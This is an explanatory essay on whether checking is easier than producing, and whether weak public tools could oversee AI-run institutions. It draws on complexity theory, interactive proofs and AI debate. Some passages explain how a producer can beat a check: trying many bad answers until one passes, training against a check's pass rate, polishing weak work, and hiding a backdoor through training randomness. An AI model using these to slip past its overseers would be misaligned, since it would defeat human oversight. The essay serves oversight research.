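# Whether verification being easier than generation lets weaker tools check AI-run institutions

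## What is the argument that a weaker checker is enough?

In computer science and AI safety, generation means producing an answer, decision, plan or proof. Verification, or checking, means deciding whether to accept one that someone else produced. For many tasks, checking takes far less work than producing. Researchers who study how to supervise advanced AI rely heavily on that difference because it suggests that people could oversee systems whose work they could not do themselves. The same idea now appears in debates about government, where AI has begun to prepare decisions that officials used to make.

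US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and labelled 445 of them "high-impact", according to Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. Further down, PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) describes unemployment claims, court cases, prescriptions and permits that US states run through AI, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026) adds benefits claims and document validation. That is still some way from an AI-run institution, meaning an agency, company or court in which AI systems make or prepare most decisions, even if people formally head it. The argument about weaker checkers looks ahead to such institutions. It goes like this:

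1. Institutions will run on AI stronger than any tool that citizens, journalists, courts or regulators can get hold of.
2. Checking a piece of work is easier than producing it.
3. So the public does not need AI as strong as the institution's. It needs only enough capability to check.

The conclusion covers only one part of accountability. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) calls an AI accountable when a forum can question a responsible party, judge what the AI did, and impose sanctions. A capable checker helps the forum judge, but it doesn't give the forum the right to ask questions or the power to impose sanctions.

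Caputo, a law professor, makes a version of the argument for government. Caputo writes that the cost of overseeing government has historically risen at least as fast as its complexity, but that AI might let the cost rise more slowly, partly because "verification is generally cheaper than generation". Caputo calls the claim falsifiable, since the proposal fails if audit costs turn out to rise in proportion to the complexity of the models. This version is about cost, and it would still hold if courts and legislatures used AI as strong as the agency's. That they could manage with weaker AI is a separate claim.

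### Why it would matter

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes the danger that a weaker checker might help avert. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems have always needed human labour and thought. A state, for example, depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and clerks and soldiers can refuse an order. AI that does the work instead removes that dependence. Even if no AI rebels and each system follows its instructions correctly, the institution as a whole can drift away from what people want.

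Once institutions no longer depend on people, people have to rely more on deliberate control, which works only to the extent that they can tell what an institution is doing. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to run too fast and at too large a scale for people to oversee, and they think AI decisions may become too complex for meaningful human review. Any review that does happen "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition".

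That remark leads to a regress. If only an AI as strong as the agency's can review the agency, somebody has to review that AI too, and the public must trust two systems it cannot follow instead of one. The two may also fail in the same places. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that when the checker and the doer share failure modes, the measured share of verified work can look steady while the true share falls.

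A weaker checker would end the regress, provided that people could test the checker itself by ordinary means. It could be small, old and cheap, and many people could hold a copy. Kulveit and colleagues do not rely on this possibility. They suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests and keep pace with the competition, which sounds like a strong tool on the public's side. But they also suggest requiring AI output to stay understandable to humans, which would let a weak tool check the institution's work.

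The question also matters for political theory. Legislatures can delegate to central banks and regulators because they can monitor them, judge their performance and take the power back. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that such arrangements tacitly assume a rough parity of understanding between governors and governed. If the gap is large enough, the agent instead understands its principal far better than the principal understands the agent. Rost is writing about a superintelligent authority, and the gap could be much smaller for an AI-run benefits office. But if a weaker checker is enough, monitoring could still work without parity.

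### Where the intuition comes from

A checker of a finished Sudoku only has to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once. Filling in the grid can take an hour of trial and error, but a child can do these 27 checks in a few minutes and catch a champion's mistake.

The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this asymmetry of verification, in the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei's next example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to code, though any layperson can quickly see whether it works. The example is weaker than it looks because the layperson can see that photos load but not whether the site leaks private messages. The quick check covers less than the engineers had to get right.

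Wei acknowledges exceptions to the asymmetry. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one. An essay may even take longer to fact-check than to write, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years.

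The asymmetry has been measured for one kind of task, searching for hard-to-find answers. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) compares how many tool calls AI models needed to find an answer and to verify a proposed one. Verification took fewer calls on most of the tasks, and the gap grew with difficulty. That is encouraging, because outsiders most want an easier way to check the hard cases. But comparing the effort of the two jobs doesn't show how weak a model could be and still do the verifying.

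Wei also observes that people can make checking easier than producing the work by preparing in advance, which matters a good deal for institutions. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases means a reviewer doesn't have to read the code. Somebody capable has to write the key first, but a government can often demand one. A benefit formula that the legislature publishes before any claim arrives works rather like an answer key.

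### Three different claims about checking

The second premise of the argument is ambiguous, because people use "checking is easier" to mean at least three different claims. To distinguish them, let $G_k(x)$ be the effort needed at capability $k$ to produce an acceptable answer to task $x$, and $V_k(x)$ the effort needed at the same capability to check an answer reliably. Let $s$ be the capability of the institution's AI, $w$ the much lower capability of the public's tool, and $B$ the maximum effort available for one check.

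- Checking is easier than producing: $V_k(x) < G_k(x)$, with the same $k$ on both sides.
- Checking is easy: $V_k(x) \le B$ for a competent checker.
- Checking is easy for someone much weaker than the producer: $V_w(x) \le B$, even when the answer came from $s$.

Only the claim about the much weaker checker supports the conclusion. Checking an answer can be easier than producing it and still be too hard for the weak tool to do in practice. If the tool could never produce the answer, $G_w(x)$ is infinite, so $V_w(x)$ is smaller even if the check would take a century. In a milder example, the textbook chapter *8.1 Oversight* points out that checking a complex mathematical proof can be exhausting and prone to mistakes, even when writing it was harder.

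Peer review shows that checking work can be easier than producing it and take fairly little effort, but it isn't evidence that a weaker checker is enough. Jan Leike, who was working on alignment at OpenAI, uses the example in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes upwards of 1,000 hours to write. Four reviews of three hours each take 12 hours, and on Leike's figures separate committees still agree 77% of the time on whether to accept, though agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right. The reviewers write such papers themselves, so their success with a fraction of the effort is no evidence that someone without their training could do the same, even with much more time.

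Leike claims that humans with AI assistance have an advantage over "similarly smart" AI systems. Applying the principle to citizens facing an agency with far better AI drops the qualifier that made it plausible. The same goes for appeals to the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which concerns whether some problems are harder to solve than to check.

### What a check has to do

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI to decide one million claims a year, and outsiders want to check its decisions. Three properties determine whether a proposed check is any good.

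*Soundness* is the property that a check rejects false claims, at least with high probability. *Completeness* is the property that it accepts true claims when someone supplies the honest evidence. Soundness alone is trivial to achieve by rejecting every claim, and completeness alone by accepting every claim. Suppose, for illustration, that 50,000 of the million decisions are wrong, and that the check misses one in ten of those and rejects 2% of the correct ones. It then accepts 5,000 wrong decisions and flags 64,000 cases, all of which someone has to review, including 19,000 that were correct.

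*Cost* is the remaining property, and it includes time, money, skill and access to evidence. Checking a million decisions at ten minutes each would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly a hundred people working full time for a year. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), this is a general feature of the technology, because a better generator lets one actor produce many more plausible items at little extra cost, while someone must apply a better verifier to each item in turn.

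Public bodies already face this problem when they check what the public sends them. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 potential cases, across 11 jurisdictions, of AI-assisted surges in submissions to government. Some German social courts attributed a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. The total work of checking can rise even if no single claim is harder to check than before. Caputo would reply that an audit, once designed, can run across many systems and cases, so the work per decision falls. How far this helps depends largely on whether an outsider wants to know about the system or about one person's claim.

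All of this assumes that errors are accidental, but a check also has to work when the producer optimises to pass it. Suppose a check wrongly accepts one bad decision in a thousand, which is excellent against honest mistakes. A producer could try a thousand different bad decisions and submit one that passes. If the check's errors are independent, the probability of finding at least one is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. With 5,000 attempts, it exceeds 99%.

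This can happen without anyone intending it. Wei welcomes the fact that "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized", and proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. This is a problem for an overseer, because if the agency's developers train or select their AI by its pass rate on the public's check, they reward any decision that passes, whether or not it is correct.

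Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, sketches a related problem. A reader cares about the quality $q$ of a document but sees only a signal $s = q + p$, where $p$ is polish. As long as good work tends to be well presented, $s$ is a decent guide to $q$, but it becomes a worse one once language models make polish easy for everybody. For example, a refusal letter with tidy reasoning and correct-looking citations used to be some evidence that an official had thought about the case.

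Leike concedes that inputs built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, and notes that even superhuman Go programs have simple exploits. Leike's hypothetical case is more worrying for weak checkers. Someone can plant a hidden backdoor in an AI model by controlling only the randomness used in training, so a reviewer who has never heard of the trick would read malicious training code and approve it. The reviewer would fail for lack of knowledge, which more time reading the code would not supply. A stronger producer is likely to know more such tricks, so robustness is hard to treat separately from the capability gap (how much stronger the system is than its checker).

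Some checks give a producer few ways to manipulate the result. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) says that a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a formal proof, "cannot be flattered". But the paper also says that translating empirical claims into a form such a program could handle is an unsolved problem, and a benefits agency makes many empirical claims.

### Five things the agency might assert

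Caputo groups benefits decisions with permits and licences, as high-volume work that applies fairly definite criteria to individual cases, and considers this the part of government that AI could most easily make comprehensible to outsiders. Technical rules, such as air-quality standards, come harder, and choices between competing values hardest. The imaginary agency belongs in the easy group. Even so, to defend a year's work it would have to assert things of very different kinds:

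1. **Its records are complete.** Every claim that arrived and every decision the AI took appears in the files the agency hands over, with nothing dropped or rewritten afterwards.
2. **It applied the formula.** Given the income, household size and other facts on file, each payment is the amount the law's formula yields.
3. **Its input data are true.** The claimant really has two children and really earned what the file states.
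4. **Its discretionary judgements were fair.** Where the law leaves room, for instance over whether someone had good cause to leave a job, the AI weighed the circumstances reasonably and treated like cases alike.
5. **Its rules serve their purpose.** The scheme relieves the hardship that the legislature set out to relieve, at a price in errors and exclusions that the public would accept.

A single refusal can involve all five. Suppose the agency turns down a woman who left her job to care for a parent, saying that she left without good cause and that her savings exceed the limit. Anyone with a calculator can compare the savings on file with the limit. But the figure may be out of date, and the letter she sent about her parent may never have reached the record. Another claimant with the same story may have received the money, and the limit itself may exclude the people the benefit was meant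 for.

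## Does complexity theory show that checking is easier than finding?

A calculator is enough to compare the savings on file with the legal limit, however strong the agency's AI is. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, has a precise account of questions whose answers are this easy to confirm. People who say that verification is easier than generation often have that account in mind, but it supports their claim less than they tend to think.

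### Certificates and the class NP

The standard example is a puzzle called 3-SAT. It has $n$ variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or", as in "$x_1$ or not $x_5$ or $x_9$". The question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true at once.

With 100 variables there are $2^{100}$ assignments, or about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$. A computer that tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. To check a proposed assignment, it only has to go through the clauses once and look for a true entry in each. For a formula with 430 clauses, that takes at most 1,290 look-ups, three per clause.

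The assignment serves as a certificate, meaning extra information supplied with a claim that makes the claim quick to check. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if it has a checking procedure $V$ that meets two conditions for every instance $x$:

- If the true answer is yes, there is a reasonably short certificate $c$ for which $V(x,c)$ accepts.
- If the true answer is no, $V(x,c)$ rejects every $c$.

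$V$ must also run in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of $x$. "Reasonably short" means that the certificate's length is bounded in the same way. The conditions are again completeness and soundness, but here soundness is perfect, so $V$ never accepts a false claim, however capable the producer is.

The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP question, whether the two classes differ, is still open. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, illustrates it with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly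 faster than trying every group of 300, but confirming a proposed group takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. Fortnow doesn't expect AI to settle P versus NP soon.

The gap between finding and checking is a conjecture about worst cases. Practical 3-SAT programs solve most 100-variable formulas in well under a second because they rule out huge groups of assignments at once. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would leave open how hard it is to solve the formulas that come up in practice.

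### The fall of the exponential time hypothesis

Until October 2026, the argument could rest on a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$. Each extra variable would multiply the work by a fixed factor, while the time needed to check an assignment would barely change.

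The hypothesis is false. OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT faster, and Fortnow gives its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For $n$ variables and $m$ clauses it is

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

where $O(\cdot)$ hides constant factors. Dividing the exponent by $n$ leaves $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Whatever $c$ the hypothesis proposed, the exponent eventually drops below $cn$. It takes its time about it, though. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant ignored, the ratio is about 0.97 at a million variables, and it reaches 0.5 only at $2^{256}$ variables, a number with 78 digits.

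The result is not in doubt. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found an algorithm of this kind on 16 October with no human input. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Simpler arguments followed, including an 18-page one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that Cook points to in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

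The algorithm does not help anyone solve formulas in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm avoids trying every assignment only on inputs with at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so on any input that a computer could hold, the algorithm is still exhaustive search. The method also does not carry over to the rest of NP. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, for example, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

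The argument for easy checking therefore loses a standard reason to think that the gap between finding and checking is exponential. It can still rest on the fact that nobody has a polynomial algorithm for 3-SAT, and nothing has changed in practice. The many results that researchers had derived from the ETH also lose their support, though Fortnow points out that they may still be true.

A month later, Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI had proved VP ≠ VNP, which supports a real gap between checking and finding. VP ≠ VNP is an analogue of P ≠ NP for computations that use only addition and multiplication. The proofs concern the permanent, a quantity computed from a square grid of numbers. Anthropic's lower bound on the work for an $n \times n$ grid is $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$, where $\Omega$ means "at least, up to a constant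 factor". This bound grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. Complexity theorists have regarded the conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, but proving it does not settle P versus NP.

Most of this is irrelevant to the benefits agency and its checkers, because P versus NP is about how much computation finding takes. The public's weak tool needs checking to take little computation, and a claim with a short certificate meets that need even if the certificate was hard to find. If somebody discovered a fast algorithm for 3-SAT tomorrow, confirming an assignment would still take 1,290 look-ups, and the public could do the finding as well. Digital signatures, which help outsiders detect forged records, are an exception because they rely on some problems being hard. The argument depends on the agency's claims having short certificates, and no theorem about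 P and NP can supply those.

### Programs that halt

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects, roughly, that NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. So the claim that checking is easier than finding in NP covers only problems where checking is already easy. It is much weaker than the general claim.

Wentworth's counterexample lies outside NP. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since one that prints "hello" and stops will do, but no program can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Alan Turing's argument for this is by contradiction. Suppose a program $H$ could always tell. Then someone could write a program $D$ that reads any program's code, uses $H$ to find out whether that program would halt when given its own code, and does the opposite, looping forever if it would halt and stopping if it wouldn't. If $D$ is given its own code, it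 halts exactly when $H$ predicts that it won't, so $H$ cannot exist.

One reply is that it is unfair to compare writing a single program with judging all possible programs, because a customer only has to judge the program they receive. The "hello" program, for example, is as easy to check as it was to write.

A fairer example is the product of two 300-digit primes. Anyone with a computer can multiply the primes, but a person who receives only the product may have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, and factoring numbers of that size is very hard. The difficulty arises because the producer has information that the checker lacks. If the producer hands over the two primes, the checker only has to multiply them and run a quick test that each is prime. Similarly, an agency that has reached a decision for a definite reason can often make the decision hard to check just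 by withholding that reason.

Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, gives a more general reply, which is that a checker can reject whatever it cannot verify and ask again. He compares this with asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is so close to six inches that it is very hard to measure, the customer can ask for a taller one. Likewise, a customer who wants a program that halts can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt. The checker then only has to recognise some class of programs that plainly halt, such as those in which every loop runs a fixed number of times, rather than solve the halting problem.

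Wentworth answers that a producer working against the checker will look for programs that *seem* plainly to halt. Christiano thinks that somebody could then point out the trick, and that the checker would see it. He cites a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and says laypeople can recognise the entries fairly quickly once someone shows them where to look. Wentworth replies that people would mostly fail to notice the tricks they cannot follow, so the lack of known examples proves little. Christiano responds that such claims can be tested in software, because a person who claims that a program has a security hole can break in.

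Christiano seems to have the better argument about software, but this is less clear for a benefits agency, because nobody can "break in" to the judgement that a woman lacked good cause to leave her job. His reply also assumes that someone capable is looking for tricks on the checker's behalf. Even if the checker is weak, the public then has to find a strong party to help it.

### What it costs to send work back

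"Ask again" is an acceptable answer for a customer who can wait or go elsewhere. Suppose the agency's AI can attach a checkable justification to 95% of its million decisions a year, and the checker sends back the rest. That leaves 50,000 people without an answer. If an official then needs two hours for each case, the agency needs about sixty full-time staff for a year. Even if the checker has made no mistake, the delay harms the claimants, whose rent is due while they wait.

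*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) describes this trade-off in general terms. If an AI has to attach a formal proof of safety before it acts, the checker stays fast, but the AI can no longer take legitimate actions whose proofs are too complex. If it also has to stop for a new check every time it changes, it is unavailable during each check, and nobody can guarantee how quickly it will respond.

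Asking again may also fail. A programmer whose code is too tangled to follow can write a simpler program that does the same job. The agency can't exchange the woman who left work to care for a parent for a claimant with a simpler life, but it can adopt a simpler rule. If the AI treats every resignation as lacking good cause, each refusal becomes very easy to check and many become unjust. A checker that rewards checkability steadily pushes the agency toward such rules, which hurt people with unusual circumstances.

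A fallible check also gives a bad decision another chance of being accepted each time the producer resubmits it with a new justification, so a checker that sends work back should count the attempts. Resubmitting doesn't help against an NP verifier, because such a verifier never accepts a certificate for a false claim.

None of this refutes Christiano's reply, but it means somebody has to decide what happens while a decision is pending. For example, the agency could keep paying an existing claimant until its justification for stopping the payments passes the check. The public would then pay for the delay through overpayments, and the agency would have a reason to make its justifications clear.

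### One wrongful decision, or none

Anyone who can name a satisfying assignment can prove that a 3-SAT formula has one. Proving that it has none means ruling out all $2^n$ assignments. In general, a "yes" answer to an NP problem claims that some certificate $c$ passes the test, while a "no" answer claims that every $c$ fails it. Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates form the class co-NP. Some unsatisfiable formulas do have short proofs of unsatisfiability, but most complexity theorists believe that no proof system has short proofs for all of them. This conjecture is also unproven, and it is at least as strong as P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP then NP would equal co-NP.

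A journalist who alleges that the agency wrongly refused somebody makes an existential claim. One file can prove it by showing that the payment doesn't match what the published formula gives for that person's income and household size. The agency's answer, that no decision was wrongful, has no obvious short certificate.

How hard the universal claim is to check depends on which decisions it covers. If it covers only last year's million decisions, and each has its own certificate, then the checker has a million small checks to do. A cheap computer can do them if each is a matter of arithmetic. The claim that the system *would* never refuse an eligible person is far harder to check. A form with 100 yes-or-no boxes can be filled in $1.27 \times 10^{30}$ ways, as many as there are assignments to the formula above, which is too many for an inspector to try. Sometimes the structure of the program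 still makes a proof possible. For example, if the program only applies the published formula, one argument about its code covers every form.

Other universal claims cover more than the files contain. "No letter from the claimant would have changed the decision" includes letters that may have gone missing, and a certificate built from the surviving records can't rule out a missing letter that would have changed it.

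Christiano uses the same asymmetry in an argument about software security. It is extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a hole, but usually easy to confirm a correct report of one. A regulator could oversee an agency this way by opening its files (with suitable privacy protection) and paying for proven errors. Excellent AI might be needed to find the errors, but not to confirm them. However, such a scheme can never show that no decision was wrongful. Fixing the reported errors leaves any unreported ones in place, and a year without reports is reassuring only if the search was thorough.

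A sensible default is therefore to put the burden of proof on whoever has access to the evidence and could meet the burden with a short certificate. If the agency refuses a claim on the grounds that the claimant has hidden savings, it should produce the bank statement. Asking the claimant to prove that she has no undeclared account anywhere would make the party with the fewest resources prove a universal claim, which civil lawyers call a *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof.

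It is fair to ask a claimant who alleges an error to point to it, but only if she can see her file. The agency should supply a certificate with each decision it has already made, because it has the records and the computing power and knew its reasons when it decided. If it claims that its system can never make a certain kind of error, it should have to prove that or withdraw the claim. Otherwise outsiders would have to search $10^{30}$ forms to refute a claim that took the agency no effort to make.

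### Does undecidability rule out checking advanced AI?

Some researchers take the halting problem much further than Wentworth does, and conclude that nobody can verify the safety of a sufficiently general AI. Gumbau Mezquita's full version of the argument starts from Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The proof uses such an algorithm to solve the halting problem. Given any program $M$, one can write a new program that first runs $M$ to the end and then behaves safely. If a program that never gets past its first stage doesn't count as safe, the new program is safe exactly when $M$ halts, so deciding whether it is safe also decides whether $M$ halts.

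Real computers are finite, and Melo and colleagues have proposed limiting AI to machines that are sure to halt. Gumbau Mezquita grants that a checker can then decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, in principle by exhaustive search. But the search may be too long to finish, as it is for chess, even though chess is finite. Boris Trakhtenbrot also proved that no algorithm can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure, which rules out certifying a system across all possible finite configurations. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no method of verification can be sound, complete and tractable at once, and adds that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safe system will stay safe after it next modifies itself.

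Rice's and Trakhtenbrot's theorems are undisputed, but they concern methods that must work for *every* program or *every* configuration. An outsider checking the benefits agency needs to check only one program, running on known machines. A method can avoid the contradiction by giving up completeness, which means rejecting some safe systems along with the unsafe ones. This is Christiano's reply again, and it has the same drawbacks.

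Gumbau Mezquita also argues against weak checkers specifically. Any checker that looks at only a finite set of inputs will miss a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all the others. A checker that could see everything would have to be as expressive as the AI, and so just as hard to verify. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that there is no safe middle ground between the two.

This result is limited because the construction depends on the system's designer knowing in advance which inputs the checker will look at. If an inspector picks cases at random after the agency has finalised its program, the designer can't know them in advance, although the inspector could still miss a rare enough fault. The construction also assumes that the checker judges the system only by its behaviour. A checker that reads the code, or a proof about the code, can cover inputs that nobody has tried.

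"As expressive as the AI" is also an easy requirement to meet. In this argument it means Turing-complete, or able to run any program given enough time and memory, and an old laptop qualifies as much as a data centre does. The regress of supervisors depends on the assumption that each supervisor keeps rewriting itself, but a small public checker could stay unchanged for twenty years.

The more useful response is for a legislature to make checkability a condition of buying software. It can require that the part of the system that calculates payments be written in a restricted language in which every program halts. It can also ask for a proof with each version and forbid updates from going live until they have passed the check. Interactive proofs similarly let a weak verifier question a prover that it doesn't trust. Gumbau Mezquita fairly counts such restrictions as sacrifices of generality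 or speed, but how much they matter depends on the job. A benefits office can calculate payments with software that doesn't rewrite its own code, and it can wait a week for a new version to pass. An AI that defends a hospital's network during an attack may not be able to wait that long.

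## How can a weak verifier test a stronger prover it does not trust?

A powerful computer multiplies two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, $A$ and $B$, and returns a matrix $C$ that is supposed to be the product. Somebody with a slow laptop wants to know whether $C$ is right. Redoing the work by the ordinary method takes about $10^9$ multiplications. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper test. The laptop fills a column $r$ with 1,000 random zeros and ones and checks whether

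$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

The verifier computes $Br$ first and then multiplies the result by $A$, so it never has to multiply two matrices. The test multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes about $3 \times 10^6$ multiplications in total.

If $C$ is correct, the two sides always agree. If $C$ is wrong, the matrix $D = AB - C$ has a nonzero entry in some row $i$ and column $j$. With every entry of $r$ except $r_j$ held fixed, entry $i$ of $Dr$ takes different values when $r_j$ is 0 and when it is 1, and at most one of those values can be zero. So a single test misses the error with probability at most 1/2. Twenty tests with fresh random columns all miss it with probability at most $2^{-20}$, less than one in a million, and together they take about a seventeenth as much computation as the full multiplication.

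$C$ has a million entries, as many as the benefits agency has decisions in a year. If only one were wrong, checking twenty at random would almost never find it. Freivalds' test does so well because each test combines all the entries, so a single error shows up in at least half of the possible tests.

All of this holds however strong the prover is, provided that it doesn't know $r$ when it sends $C$. If it did, it could put errors in a column where $r$ has a zero, and the test would multiply them by zero. Randomness helps the weak verifier because the prover has to commit to an answer before it learns what the check will be. If it knew the check in advance, it could try a thousand bad answers in private and submit one that passes.

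### Conversations with an all-powerful prover

An interactive proof extends this to a longer exchange. The verifier sends the prover a series of random challenges and decides from the replies whether to accept the claim. The protocol must be complete and must be sound against every prover, however powerful.

Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a polynomial-time verifier can check in such a conversation. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. PSPACE contains both NP and co-NP, so the verifier can check even claims of the form "there is none", for which short certificates often seem not to exist.

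For example, a prover can show that a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses has no satisfying assignment. The parties first turn each clause into arithmetic. "$x_1$ or not $x_5$ or $x_9$" becomes $1-(1-x_1)\,x_5\,(1-x_9)$, which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The product of all 430 expressions, $g$, is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other. The prover's claim is then that the sum of $g$ over all $2^{100}$ assignments is zero. Both parties calculate modulo a prime $p$ larger than $2^{100}$, and proceed as follows:

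1. The prover leaves $x_1$ open, sums $g$ over all values of the other 99 variables, and sends the result, a polynomial $g_1$ in $x_1$ alone.
2. The verifier checks that $g_1(0)+g_1(1)$ equals the claimed total. It then picks a random number $r_1$ below $p$ and asks the prover to justify the value $g_1(r_1)$ in the same way, with $r_1$ in place of $x_1$.
3. After 100 rounds, every variable has a random number in its place, and the verifier works out $g$ at that point for itself.

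If the formula does have a satisfying assignment, the true $g_1$ fails the verifier's addition check, so the prover has to send a false one. Two different polynomials of degree at most 430 agree at no more than 430 points, so at the verifier's random point the false polynomial almost certainly gives a false value, which the prover must then defend in the next round. This continues until the verifier computes the last value itself and catches the error. The prover's chance of escaping detection is below $43{,}000/2^{100}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-26}$. The polynomials serve the same purpose as the random column in Freivalds' test, because they make a single satisfying assignment among $2^{100}$ change the correct answer to nearly every question the verifier might ask.

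The theorem places no limit on the prover's power because an honest prover may need an astronomical amount of computation. Later "doubly efficient" protocols, beginning with one by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, apply to computations that a real machine can run. The prover runs in polynomial time, and the verifier runs in time nearly proportional to the length of the input.

### When the computation has to ask a person

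At the end of the 3-SAT protocol, the verifier evaluates the formula at enormous numbers that stand for neither true nor false. It can do this because it has the whole formula written out. An official judging whether a woman had good cause to leave her job has no such formula, and cannot say how they would judge her claim if the answer to "did she leave to care for a parent?" were 7,341 instead of yes or no.

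Theorists model a judgement like this as an oracle, a function that a computation can query without seeing how it works. Databases, laboratory tests and web searches can also be oracles. A protocol "relativizes" if its guarantees hold for any oracle. The theorem IP = PSPACE does not relativize. As Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, it is false once computations may query an oracle.

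No protocol can avoid this in general. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that for some computations that make $t$ oracle queries, every sound protocol requires the verifier to make a number of queries proportional to $t$. This holds even if the prover and verifier exchange many messages, and even if the protocol only has to resist provers with limited computing power.

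The proof uses a claim that changes from true to false if any one of the $t$ answers changes, and compares two worlds that differ in one answer. In the first, the claim is true and the honest prover sends a convincing message. In the second, the claim is false, but a dishonest prover can send the same message by running the honest prover's program with the first world's answer in place of the changed one. A verifier that asks about far fewer than $t$ answers will probably not ask about the one that differs. It then sees the same thing in both worlds, so if it accepts the true claim, it also accepts the false one.

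"None of our million decisions was unreasonable" is a claim of this sort. Nobody can combine a million judgements into one question, so if just one decision was unreasonable, a verifier who asks officials about a thousand of the cases will miss it 99.9% of the time. Barbara and colleagues work with oracles whose answers are random. Real officials are more predictable, and a protocol could exploit the pattern in their judgements if somebody first wrote that pattern down.

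### Adding a second prover

Debate gets around this obstacle by having another AI look for the bad case. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss.

To work out which problems debate could let a judge settle, they replace the human with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$. If $H$ answers the question $q$ alone, it can settle the problems in P. If one AI supplies an answer $x$ for $H$ to check, the pair can settle the problems in NP, which have the form "there is an $x$ for which $H(q,x)$ accepts". If an opponent can reply with $y$, the form becomes "there is an $x$ such that for every $y$, $H(q,x,y)$ accepts", and each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number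 of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfectly played debates can settle every problem in PSPACE.

Their example is counting the prime numbers below $2^{100}$. Alice states the total and the number of primes in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob names a half that is wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and one primality test, although the full count covers more than $10^{30}$ numbers.

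This result, unlike IP = PSPACE, still holds when an oracle is added, because the judge needs the oracle only for the last small dispute. If the agency claims that none of its decisions was unreasonable, its opponent names one refusal, and the judge asks an official about that one. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), if debate can settle a problem, it can do so with the judge inspecting only $O(\log n)$ bits of the transcript, where $n$ is the length of the input. When $n$ is a million, $\log_2 n$ is about 20.

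All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting, and researchers have since tested it with human and model judges. Their theorem also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, which the honest side would need in some debates.

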